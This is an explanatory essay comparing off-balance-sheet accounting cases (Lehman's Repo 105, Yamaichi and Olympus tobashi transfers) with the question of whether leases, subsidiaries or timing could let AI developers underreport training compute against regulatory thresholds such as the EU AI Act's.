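# Off-balance-sheet structuring and AI compute thresholds: whether leases, subsidiaries and timed contracts could hide training compute

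## Reported totals and training compute

Off-balance-sheet structuring means arranging a company's transactions so that an asset or obligation that matters to the company does not appear on its balance sheet. The investment bank Lehman Brothers used temporary sales of securities this way before it collapsed in 2008, and some Japanese firms moved loss-making investments to other entities for a similar purpose. A reported total is a figure that a company must disclose and that others use to judge or regulate it. Investors and regulators judged these companies by reported totals that left out part of what the companies owed or had lost.

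Some AI laws now also rely on a reported total, in this case a model's training compute, which is the amount of computation used to train it. A developer whose model exceeds a set threshold (10^25 operations under the European Union's AI Act) takes on extra legal duties. Leading developers rent much of their hardware, some belong to larger corporate groups, and training runs in stages over months. This raises a worry familiar from accounting, that leases, subsidiaries or timing could keep the total under the threshold. Whether they could depends partly on how computation differs from debt.

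### Three accounting ideas

A balance sheet is a list of what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities). Whatever would remain if the company sold the assets and paid off the liabilities is the shareholders' equity, so the two sides always match:

assets = liabilities + equity

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) describes a balance sheet as a snapshot of the end of the reporting period. A balance sheet therefore does not show money that came in and went out again between two snapshots.

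A leverage ratio compares a company's own capital with everything it holds. D'Hulster's *The Leverage Ratio* (2009), a World Bank note on bank regulation, divides a bank's core capital (roughly, equity and reserves minus intangible items such as goodwill) by its total assets minus the same intangibles. With capital of 4 and assets of 100, the ratio is 4%, and its inverse, the leverage multiple, is 25. If the assets then lose 2 in value, capital halves, the ratio falls to about 2% and the multiple rises to 49. If the bank could instead move 20 of its original assets, and the 20 of borrowing that paid for them, off the balance sheet, its ratio would rise to 5% without any new capital. That change was significant relative to the minimums US regulators set at the time, which were 3% for the strongest banks and 4% for the others.

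Consolidation means adding the accounts of controlled entities to those of the parent, as if they were one company. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), part of the international accounting rules, requires a parent to do this for the entities it controls, with an exception for certain investment firms. The combined accounts leave out loans between members of the group, because a group cannot owe money to itself. Without consolidation, a parent could borrow through a subsidiary and report less debt than the group owed.

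### What to count, whose amounts, and when

Every reported total depends on what is counted, whose amounts are added together, and the date or period measured, so the same business can have different totals.

The choice of what to count can greatly change a bank's reported totals. International accounting rules let a bank offset fewer of its derivative contracts against each other than US rules do. D'Hulster points out that the same bank therefore reports more assets, and a lower leverage ratio, under the international rules. Loan guarantees commit a bank's money without appearing on its balance sheet, and Canada's leverage ratio included them while the US ratio did not. For AI, the equivalent dispute is over which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of data. The European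 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also include fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) and the computation that generates private synthetic data. Heim and Koessler thought the difference was small because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training. But they wrote before reasoning models, whose developers put far more computation into the later stages.

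Under the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, which sets out the ideas behind its standards, a company can report for the parent alone, for the parent with its subsidiaries, or for several entities that have no parent in common, provided that the boundary is not arbitrary or incomplete. Estimating how much computing capacity each large AI developer uses raises the same question of whose amounts to combine. Microsoft and Amazon run other companies' models on their own cloud services, and it is unclear whose computing that is. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, decides by looking at who pays for the computing and who books the revenue. It counts the computing behind Anthropic's models on these services as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It does not count such computing as OpenAI's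 for the period before 2026, because OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that this decision can change a developer's estimate by 10 to 25%. These figures are for capacity, most of them unconnected with any one training run, but the same attribution problem applies to training compute.

The date matters most for figures that can go down again. International banking rules require banks to keep a minimum leverage ratio at all times but to calculate the published figure as of the end of the quarter. The Basel Committee, which sets these rules, said in its *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018) that unusual swings in money markets around those dates had led it to suspect that banks were shrinking for a few days to publish better ratios. Some countries make banks average daily or month-end figures instead, which reduces the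 effect of a brief dip.

### A stock and a running sum

Debt reported at the end of a quarter is the amount owed on that day, so it can fall just before the reporting date and return just after. But training compute is a running total that only increases, so a developer who switched off every chip on the reporting date would not reduce it.

Counting training compute as a running total rules out the simplest form of window dressing, but someone still has to decide when the count starts and stops and which work it includes. The closer parallel in accounting is the income statement, which adds up a year's revenue. A company can't make last spring's sales disappear, but it can argue about which year or subsidiary they belong to. For training compute, the period is the development of one model, and its limits are much less obvious than those of a calendar year.

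Training compute is different from computing capacity, which is a stock. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the computation used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, capacity is the speed the car can reach. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia processor). That figure does not show how much computation was used to train any one model.

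### Estimating training compute

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 such chips running for a year, or 53,000 running for a week.

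There are two standard ways to arrive at the figure. The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they are in use, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach. Utilisation is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), puts it between 20% and 60% for language models.

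The European Commission's worked example is an image generator with one billion parameters, whose developer disclosed 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. Chip-hours already combine N and L, so N · L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2×10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3×10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, C is about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

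The other estimate starts from the model and needs no knowledge of the machines:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the Commission gets 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models activate only some of them at a time, and for these Erben and colleagues count only the active ones.

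The formula is crude but gives a close estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06×10^25, about 7% more. Someone who knows about the chips, and only such a person, can also check the total against the hardware. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8×10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual. A developer who declared a tenth of the true figure would have to explain what the chips were doing for the other two months.

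Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the true figure. This margin matters near a threshold, because a developer could in good faith report 9×10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1×10^25 and so stay below the European threshold of 10^25. The margin is small compared with the industry's growth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is about 30% every two months. The margin makes no legal difference for models as large as xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold.

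### Why lawmakers start with compute

Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so lawmakers can use it to pick out the riskiest models early and impose duties on them. Heim and Koessler give this as a main reason for preferring training compute to other measures. Nobody can test a model's abilities before its developer finishes it, or count its users before it goes on sale. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and companies that rent out hardware can in principle confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because computation costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

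None of this would help if compute had nothing to do with risk. The link runs through what researchers call scaling laws: as training compute grows, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Useful and dangerous abilities tend to improve as well, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP and then improved quickly. The link also drifts. According to research cited in the same article, better algorithms are worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months, so a fixed threshold corresponds to ever more capable models. Erben and colleagues add that it has weakened as developers find other routes to better performance, such as letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. They still consider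 compute the best measure available before release. (Lennart Heim is an author of both this study and the 2024 paper, so the two are not independent votes.)

Supporters therefore defend the compute threshold as a first filter. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, which should determine what precautions the model needs. *Beyond Training* (2026), which is mostly about the compute models use after release, still accepts the threshold as a "useful pre-screen" at the training stage.

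Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a weaker and less risky model. This is a good argument about developers who actually use less compute, but it doesn't address those who use the same amount and report less, which is the case that resembles Lehman's.

### What a cloud lease gives its customer

Much of the concern about leases arises because OpenAI and Anthropic, as Epoch AI notes, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from compute providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts that give it use of the same chips for years.

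The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework* treats ownership of a physical object as a set of separate rights: to use the object, to sell rights over it, and to pledge it for a loan. A customer who leases chips gets the right to use them for the length of the contract, and the provider keeps the other rights. During that time, the customer decides what the chips work on and keeps the resulting model. The Framework's test of control is whether a company can direct the use of a resource and obtain the benefits from it, so a company can control a right of use without owning the machine. Arrangements in which the provider runs a finished model on its own service are different, since the developer may have no say over those chips. For training, N in the hardware formula is the number of chips used, including rented ones, because a rented chip performs as many operations as an owned one.

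Some readers of the current rules conclude that developers can hide little compute, because a threshold attached to the model already counts all the computation that went into it, whoever owned the chips. Others reply that a complete definition is of limited use when no outsider can see the whole total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports this view, observing that existing rules depend on figures that developers report themselves and that no independent technical mechanism verifies. A third group would have the law count something else. Some of them consider compute a poor guide to risk, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests of pre-training compute. Others argue that a threshold could attach to the organisation instead of the model, an option that *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) raises.

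## How Repo 105 lowered Lehman's reported leverage

Lehman Brothers was the fourth-largest investment bank in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. The bankruptcy court ordered an inquiry into the failure, led by the lawyer Anton Valukas. One of the nine volumes of his *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) covers a transaction that Lehman's staff called Repo 105. Lehman used it at the end of each quarter to take tens of billions of dollars of securities off its balance sheet for about a week, which lowered the leverage it reported.

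Lehman maintained that it had followed the accounting rules, but nobody who relied on its figures could see what it had left out.

### An ordinary repo

A repo is a sale of securities with an agreement to buy them back soon, so it works like a secured loan. Suppose Lehman needs $100 overnight. It hands a lender government bonds worth about $102 and receives $100 in cash. The next day it repays the $100 with interest and gets its bonds back. The extra $2 of bonds, called the haircut, protects the lender if the bonds lose value. Any interest the bonds pay in the meantime still goes to Lehman. Investment banks finance much of the securities they trade this way, and Lehman did tens of billions of dollars of repos every day.

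An ordinary repo cannot make a bank look less indebted than it was before, because accountants treat the repo as a loan. The bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet, the cash appears as a new asset, and the duty to repay it appears as a new liability. If the bank borrows $100, its total assets and total debt both rise by $100, so its leverage rises too. If it then uses the cash to pay off other debt, both totals fall back to where they started.

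### The accounting test

A Repo 105 used the same contracts, the same kinds of securities and largely the same lenders as an ordinary repo, but Lehman handed over more collateral. It gave at least $105 of bonds for every $100 it borrowed, or $108 of shares in a version it called Repo 108. (Lehman applied the same accounting policy to both, and "Repo 105" here covers both.) Most lenders had not asked for the extra collateral. Lehman offered it because of SFAS 140, the US accounting standard that set out when a company could treat a transfer of financial assets as a sale.

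Under SFAS 140, a transfer counted as a sale only if the seller gave up control of the assets, which required three conditions. The assets had to be beyond the reach of the seller and its creditors, even if the seller went bankrupt. The buyer had to be free to pledge or exchange them. And the seller could not keep effective control through an agreement that both entitled and obliged it to buy them back.

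A repo could meet the last condition even though it is an agreement to buy something back, because the seller's right to get its securities back counted as control only if the seller was sure of being able to exercise it. If the lender failed to return the bonds, the seller would have to buy replacements, so it needed to hold enough cash from the deal to cover "substantially all" of their cost. Under the standard, cash worth 98% of the securities was typically enough. The standard left the exact boundary to judgement, but added that other arrangements typically fell well outside it.

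The haircut determines this percentage:

- ordinary repo: 100 / 102 = 98%
- Repo 105: 100 / 105 = 95%
- Repo 108: 100 / 108 = 93%

Lehman concluded that cash worth 95% of the bonds would not cover substantially all of the cost of replacing them, and that it had therefore given up control. It still had to buy the bonds back a week later at a fixed price. The result was perverse: by putting up more security for the same loan, Lehman could report less debt. (US standard-setters later removed this part of the test.)

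Lehman recorded no debt for the $100. It recorded a $5 asset because it had the right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100.

To show that it met the first condition, about bankruptcy, a company normally got a lawyer's written opinion that the transfer was a true sale. Lehman generally could not get such an opinion under US law, according to its own accounting policy. In 2001 the London law firm Linklaters provided one under English law, addressed to Lehman's London broker, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), and updated it in 2004 and 2006. The 2006 version, the only one Valukas could find, was for the broker's sole benefit, although Lehman could show it to its auditors. It did not mention US accounting rules.

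Lehman's US companies therefore sent their bonds through London. A US company transferred them to the London affiliate in an internal repo with no haircut. The affiliate then did the Repo 105 with an outside bank such as Mizuho, Barclays or UBS, and passed the cash back. When the deal ended, the bonds returned by the same route. US companies accounted for $14.9 billion of the $49.1 billion outstanding at the end of February 2008. John Feraca, who ran the desk responsible for the trades, recalled that "there was never any angst" about the difference between US and English law.

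The bonds came off Lehman's balance sheet only when an outside bank held them and Lehman booked the transfer as a sale. Moving them to the London affiliate did not remove them, because Lehman consolidated the affiliate in its group accounts. The affiliate was useful because it could obtain a legal opinion under English law. A rule requiring Lehman to include all its subsidiaries in its group accounts was already in force and did not prevent Repo 105.

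The accounting test could have prevented it. If the transactions had failed the test, the bonds and the debt would have stayed on the balance sheet every day of the quarter, whatever dates Lehman chose.

### From a sale to lower leverage

Lehman lowered its reported leverage by booking repos as sales and then using the cash to pay off other debts, such as ordinary repos. The first step alone did not lower leverage, because cash replaced the bonds and total assets stayed the same.

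The table shows a simplified bank with $350 billion of assets and $25 billion of equity. Leverage is assets divided by equity, and a lower number looks safer. The first three rows show an ordinary repo, and the last three show a Repo 105 with the same starting point.

| Step ($ billion) | Securities | Cash | Total assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 340 | 10 | 350 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
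| Ordinary repo for 50 | 340 | 60 | 400 | 375 | 25 | 16 |
| Cash pays off other debt | 340 | 10 | 350 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
| Repo 105 for 50 | 290 | 60 | 350 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
| Cash pays off other debt | 290 | 10 | 300 | 275 | 25 | 12 |
| New borrowing buys the securities back | 340 | 10 | 350 | 325 | 25 | 14 |

(The table leaves out the extra collateral. It does not affect the totals, because an asset of the same value replaces it.)

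If the quarter ends with the bank in the position shown in the fifth row, it reports leverage of 12. It must still raise $50 billion within days to buy back the securities, but its balance sheet shows neither that obligation nor the securities.

Lehman's real figures were close to these. It promoted a measure called net leverage, which is net assets divided by tangible equity. Net assets exclude goodwill, certain restricted cash and, above all, the securities Lehman held in connection with its lending. Tangible equity is shareholders' equity plus some long-term subordinated debt, minus goodwill and similar items. At the end of May 2008, Lehman had net assets of $327.8 billion and tangible equity of $27.2 billion, so its net leverage was 12.1. Adding back the $50.4 billion of Repo 105 raises net assets to $378.2 billion and net leverage to 13.9.

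Valukas made the same calculation for earlier quarters, on the assumption that Lehman would have raised the same money through ordinary repos:

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

According to the auditor's working papers, Lehman considered an item material to the decision to reopen a closed balance sheet if it moved net leverage by 0.1, typically about $1.8 billion. Repo 105 lowered net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9, which is 17 to 19 times the 0.1 threshold. William Schlich of Ernst & Young, the lead partner on the audit, told Valukas that the threshold was Lehman's and that the auditor had no fixed rule for balance-sheet items.

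Repo 105 made Lehman's net leverage look lower in both February and May 2008, but it did not make the improvement that Lehman announced between those dates look larger. Reported net leverage fell by 3.3 points and would have fallen by 3.4 without Repo 105, because Lehman used about the same amount on both dates. Over a longer period, the transactions did improve the trend. Lehman's use of Repo 105 doubled between November 2006 and May 2008, and reported net leverage fell by 2.4 points, when it would have fallen by 1.9 without the transactions.

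### The reporting date

From the middle of 2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman held large amounts of property and loans that it could not sell without heavy losses. Selling at low prices would also have cast doubt on the values it gave to the assets it kept. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, told Valukas that raising new equity had "a perception issue".

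Lehman could not use Repo 105 to remove its troubled assets directly, because its policy allowed only securities that were easy to trade. It looked into using mortgages and other less liquid assets but could not find willing lenders. It mostly used government bonds and the debt of US housing agencies. In effect, Lehman temporarily removed some of its safest assets so that it could keep the troubled ones and report smaller total assets.

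Most of the transactions lasted seven to ten days, and their volume rose at the end of each quarter and fell afterwards. Lehman had $31.0 billion outstanding on 22 February 2008, $40.0 billion on 28 February and $49.1 billion on 29 February, the last day of the quarter. Two weeks later it had $12.8 billion. The total was $24.7 billion at the end of April and reached $50.4 billion on 30 May, as the next quarter was ending. Clement Bernard, the finance chief of Lehman's bond division, recalled that traders could move more than $2 billion in an hour at the end of a quarter. On 28 February Kaushik Amin, who ran one of the division's trading groups, wrote "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it" when he asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or ordinary sales.

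The cost of Repo 105 is good evidence of its purpose, because Lehman could have borrowed the same money from the same lenders more cheaply with ordinary repos. Lenders generally charged a higher interest rate on a Repo 105, even though it gave them more protection. Michael McGarvey, a Lehman finance manager, thought the lenders knew why Lehman wanted the deals and tried to charge it more for them. Lehman also had to finance the extra collateral with more expensive long-term funding. Some witnesses told Valukas that the transactions also served to raise cash, but they too accepted that the main aim was to meet balance-sheet targets.

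The limits that Lehman's managers set on Repo 105 are harder to interpret. In 2006 they capped the total at $22 billion, and they later raised the cap to $25 billion. The part that applied to bonds was $17 billion, about the same as Lehman's tangible equity at the time, so bond transactions could lower net leverage by roughly one point. Under other rules, the amount outstanding during a month should be about 80% of the month-end figure, and the month-end figure should not exceed 120% of the daily average.

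Paolo Tonucci, the treasurer, said Lehman set the cap to prevent a sudden jump in its balance sheet if the accounting rules changed, and to keep its traders from becoming dependent on the device. Edward Grieb, the financial controller, said the 80% and 120% rules were meant to ensure that the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas was not persuaded. He reasoned that a transaction that made business sense would not need a limit on its quarter-end peak unless the aim was to avoid attention. Tonucci's explanation is plausible for the cap, but it does not explain why Lehman would want to smooth the peaks. Lehman broke the 120% rule at every quarter-end after early 2006, and from mid-2007 it went far over the cap as well.

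The daily figures allow an estimate of how much of the distortion came from the reporting date. For most of the time between early March and mid-May 2008, Lehman had $20 billion to $25 billion of Repo 105 outstanding. With tangible equity of about $27 billion, that would have lowered its net leverage by 0.7 to 0.9 points, compared with a reduction of 1.8 points at the end of May. A rule requiring Lehman to publish a daily average would have removed perhaps half of the effect. The rest came from the sale treatment, which kept some bonds off the balance sheet all quarter. Only the sale treatment has a parallel in training compute, because a developer could lower its reported total by interpreting what counts in its own favour.

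### What Lehman did not disclose

If Lehman had published the amount of Repo 105 outstanding, any analyst could have added it back and calculated a leverage ratio of 13.9. The same accounting treatment and dates would then have misled far fewer people.

In its annual and quarterly reports, Lehman said that it treated repos as financings, but did not mention that Repo 105 was an exception. Martin Kelly, who became financial controller in December 2007, said that someone who read the reports from cover to cover would have learned nothing about Repo 105. In March 2008 Erin Callan, then chief financial officer, told analysts that Lehman was trying to provide "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet". She attributed the fall in leverage to sales of less liquid assets.

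Lehman also left Repo 105 out of its presentations to the three main rating agencies in May and June 2008, in which it cited its lower leverage to argue against a downgrade. Lehman estimated internally that a one-notch downgrade would require it to post another $1.7 billion of collateral.

When Valukas described the transactions to analysts at the agencies, Eileen Fahey of Fitch said that they "sounded like fraud". Diane Hinton of Standard & Poor's would have wanted to know about them, and said that it made no difference that the bonds were easy to sell. Timothy Geithner, who had led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at the time, said that the practice would have been "a huge issue" at a bank it supervised. (Lehman's main regulator was the Securities and Exchange Commission.)

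Others thought it mattered less. Amin called the transactions "completely irrelevant", because the bonds were liquid and the transactions did not change Lehman's risks. Peter Nerby of Moody's said net leverage had limited value for his agency's ratings, though he too would have wanted to know about a reduction of this size. Matthew Eichner, who worked on the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision of investment banks, said its monitors gave little weight to leverage figures, and that knowing the amounts would not have shown them "that something was terribly wrong".

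This is partly right, because a government bond that leaves the balance sheet for a week carries little risk of loss, and leverage is a crude measure of how safe a bank is. But these are reasons to give net leverage less weight, and Lehman was asking investors and rating agencies to give it more. They also leave out Lehman's obligation to find $50 billion a few days into the new quarter, when lenders were becoming more cautious. Similarly, even if training compute is a poor guide to risk, a regulator that uses the figure needs it to be accurate.

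### Who knew

Lehman's internal balance sheets had a column for Repo 105, and from April 2008 senior executives received a daily report on its effect. In an email that month Bart McDade, who became president in June, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". He then set a limit of $25 billion for the third quarter, half of what Lehman had used in the second. Staff expected the practice to end in the fourth quarter, but Lehman went bankrupt two weeks into that quarter.

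Kelly said he had warned two successive chief financial officers, Callan and Ian Lowitt, that the transactions were very large, were concentrated at quarter-ends, and could damage Lehman's reputation if they became public. In his view, "there was no substance to the transactions".

How much Fuld knew is disputed. He told Valukas that he did not remember Repo 105 at all, and The Economist (2010) also reported his denial in its coverage of the findings. McDade remembered taking him through the quarter-end amounts in June 2008. In March, Fuld had received papers for an executive meeting that gave the February figure, although he does not seem to have attended. His lawyer said that Fuld could not open email attachments. Valukas left it to a court to decide whom to believe. The board of directors had not known about the practice.

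Matthew Lee, the whistleblower, was a senior vice president who handled the accounting for Lehman's global balance sheet. In May 2008 he wrote to senior managers about problems in the company's accounts, and in June he told Ernst & Young about Repo 105. He later told Valukas that Lehman sold the assets four or five days before the quarter ended and bought them back four or five days after the next one began. He pointed out that this lowered leverage only if Lehman used the cash to pay off another debt, and said he could see no legitimate business purpose in the transactions.

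Lehman discussed Repo 105 with its auditor, Ernst & Young, before adopting it in 2001, and in 2008 the auditor's staff checked the value of the small assets that the transactions created. But Ernst & Young did not tell the audit committee of Lehman's board about the transactions or about Lee's allegations.

### The legal claims

Valukas had to decide whether there were "colorable" claims, meaning claims with enough evidence to put before a court, not whether anyone was liable. He found such claims against Fuld and three former chief financial officers, Callan, Lowitt and Chris O'Meara, for breaching their duties to the company by exposing it to liability for misleading reports. He found another against Ernst & Young for professional negligence, on grounds that included its failure to challenge the reports and its silence towards the audit committee.

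Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met the SFAS 140 test, because the claims did not depend on it. If the transactions were sales for accounting purposes, Lehman did not have to record the debt on its balance sheet. But US disclosure rules required its managers to discuss known events that were reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The managers knew Lehman would have to repay tens of billions of dollars within days. He concluded that a court could find the reports materially misleading even if every entry in the accounts was correct.

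According to The Economist, Ernst & Young's defence was that Lehman's reporting followed accounting principles. That would answer a charge that Lehman broke the accounting rules, but it is a weaker answer to Valukas's charge that Lehman misled its readers while following them.

The later cases ended in settlements, and no trial decided whether Repo 105 had passed the SFAS 140 test. Lehman's former directors and officers settled a suit by investors for $90 million, which their insurers paid, and Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, settled with investors for $99 million. New York's attorney general had also sued Ernst & Young in December 2010, and the firm paid $10 million to settle that case in 2015, with no finding of wrongdoing. The Securities and Exchange Commission never brought charges against Lehman's executives.

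## How tobashi transfers hid losses at Yamaichi and Olympus

Lehman used Repo 105 to take sound bonds off its balance sheet for about a week at a time, while two Japanese companies kept bad investments off theirs for years. Both used tobashi, which means moving loss-making investments to another entity so that the loss does not appear in the owner's accounts. Yamaichi Securities, one of Japan's four largest brokers, had about ¥265 billion of hidden losses when it closed in 1997. Olympus, which makes cameras and endoscopes, hid losses of more than ¥100 billion and admitted it only in 2011.

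### The basic transfer

Tobashi has no single agreed definition, according to *山一証券に係るいわゆる「とばし」事件*, the Financial Services Agency's account of the Yamaichi case. Usually, a company holds securities that have fallen in value, and a broker privately arranges for another company to buy them at about their book value. Book value is the figure in the seller's accounts, normally what it paid. Nobody would pay that price without protection, so the seller or the broker agrees to bear the loss by promising to buy the securities back at a fixed price, guaranteeing the buyer's debts or supplying the money.

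Tobashi is easier if the two companies have different year-ends. If one closes its books in March and the other in September, the first can sell the securities to the second in March and take them back before September, so neither holds them on its own reporting date.

Suppose a company has ¥100 billion in cash, and shares that cost ¥100 billion but are now worth ¥40 billion. It deposits the cash at a bank as security, and the bank lends ¥100 billion to a friendly fund. The fund uses the loan to buy the shares from the company at their original price.

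| ¥ billion | Cash | Shares at market value | Bank loan | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company before the transfer | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| Company after the transfer | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Fund after the transfer | 0 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| Company and fund consolidated | 200 | 40 | 100 | 140 |

The company now reports ¥60 billion more equity than it has. The fund can repay only ¥40 billion of its loan, and the bank would take the rest from the company's deposit. Consolidating the fund would reveal the loss only if the accounts also showed the shares at market value. If they showed the shares at original cost, they would still report equity of ¥200 billion.

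### Yamaichi's clients and dummy companies

In the late 1980s Yamaichi managed investments for corporate clients and promised many of them a minimum return. Inspectors later found that it had made such promises to 86 clients between May 1989 and September 1991. When an account fell short, Yamaichi arranged for the client to sell its losing shares to another client just before the year-end, at or above their purchase price, and buy them back the following year.

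The transfers were meant to get past one reporting date, and until about 1990 the shares mostly went back to their first owner afterwards. As the stock market fell and the losses grew, some clients refused to take the shares back, so Yamaichi had to keep finding new buyers.

After public anger at brokers who compensated favoured clients for losses, Japan banned the practice by law from January 1992. Most of Yamaichi's clients closed their accounts and accepted their losses. The Japan Times' *SESC files accusation against Yamaichi over false statements* (1998) reported that seven companies still held securities for which Yamaichi could find no other buyer. In November 1991 Yamaichi decided to take over these securities and keep them off its books.

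The undisputed facts in a shareholder suit against Yamaichi's auditor, set out in a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, show how the takeover worked. Yamaichi set up five small companies, including Nihon Factor and NF Capital. On paper, Yamaichi had borrowed money from the seven clients and given them the securities as collateral. Three of the new companies repaid these supposed loans on Yamaichi's behalf and collected the collateral. In substance, Yamaichi had bought the securities at book value, though they carried unrealised losses of ¥120.7 billion.

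Yamaichi also supplied the money. It lent government bonds to the five companies, which sold them back to Yamaichi for cash through repos. Yamaichi's accounts therefore showed claims on the five companies instead of losses. The shareholders argued that the companies could never have paid these claims in full because they had no business and no assets except the securities.

Japanese law required an outside audit of any company with liabilities of ¥20 billion or more. To avoid one, Yamaichi spread the securities over the five companies, gave the companies different year-ends, and moved securities between them so that each had liabilities below ¥20 billion on its own reporting date. The different year-ends were necessary because five companies just under the limit could owe at most ¥100 billion between them, and the losses alone were larger than that. With different year-ends, a company could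 go over the limit between its own reporting dates.

This part of the scheme combined structuring, which means splitting one transaction into smaller ones that each stay below a threshold, with timing like Lehman's. It worked because the audit threshold applied to each company separately and on one day a year. A compute threshold would also be vulnerable to structuring if it applied separately to each company's share of a training run.

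Yamaichi also had losses of about ¥95 billion overseas, roughly two-thirds from its own bond trading. Yamaichi's Australian subsidiary and companies in the Bahamas, among others, bought the losing securities at book value. They covered the loss with specially designed bonds that paid much of their interest in advance. The early interest counted as income, but the bonds were then worth far less than their face value. The bonds ended up in the Australian subsidiary, which placed them with banks through repos. The shareholders argued that Yamaichi should have recorded these repos as loans.

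### Denial and collapse

The Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission started work in 1992 as part of the Ministry of Finance, according to the Financial Services Agency. In February 1993 its inspectors asked Yamaichi about tobashi deals. Yamaichi answered that it had none, and no other off-balance-sheet debts. After its collapse, Yamaichi admitted that this had been false.

How much the ministry knew is less clear. The finance minister, Mitsuzuka, said he had learned of the debts only the week before the collapse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4th-Largest Brokerage Company in Japan Fails*. But the Shashi's *Parking discretionary-account losses, and moving them off balance sheet through unconsolidated subsidiaries*, a page on a company-history website, states that the ministry knew from 1991. It cites testimony in Yamaichi's internal investigation that a bureau chief had urged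 an early solution. Officials may have known things they did not tell the minister, but the evidence for this is second-hand.

Yamaichi's published results were badly wrong by then. The table compares the balance of profit or loss that it reported at each year-end with the figure that the Financial Services Agency gives as correct:

| Year to March | Reported (¥ billion) | Correct (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
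| 1995 | −44.5 | −277.6 |
| 1996 | +15.9 | −222.1 |
| 1997 | −156.2 | −428.0 |

Regulators could order a broker to suspend its business if its capital was too low for the risks it took. Yamaichi reported a capital ratio of 240% for March 1997. According to findings from the criminal case, which the shareholders quoted, the correct figure was minus 91%.

In November 1997 the failures of another broker and a large bank frightened investors, and Yamaichi's share price fell from ¥252 in late October to ¥59 on 19 November. Three days later the ministry announced the hidden debts, and on 24 November Yamaichi's board decided to close the business. The hidden losses that day were ¥158.3 billion in Japan and ¥106.6 billion overseas. The Japanese losses had grown by almost a third since the takeover because concealing them cost money. *山一証券破綻の研究* (Kawahara 2002), a thesis by a former Yamaichi employee,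 puts the company's shortfall at ¥160.2 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 1999. Yamaichi could not repay its emergency loan from the Bank of Japan. In 2000 a Tokyo court convicted the former chairman and the former president of filing false reports.

### Why Olympus moved its losses

Olympus began to speculate in financial markets after the yen rose sharply in 1985 and cut its profits. It lost money when Japanese share prices collapsed, took bigger risks to win it back, and lost more. Olympus' *略称・用語一覧*, a January 2012 report by three outside lawyers on its directors' liability, puts the unrealised losses at about ¥95 billion in 1998, roughly 20 times the parent company's annual profit at the time. The lawyers took most of their facts from a third-party committee of five lawyers and an accountant that had investigated Olympus in late 2011.

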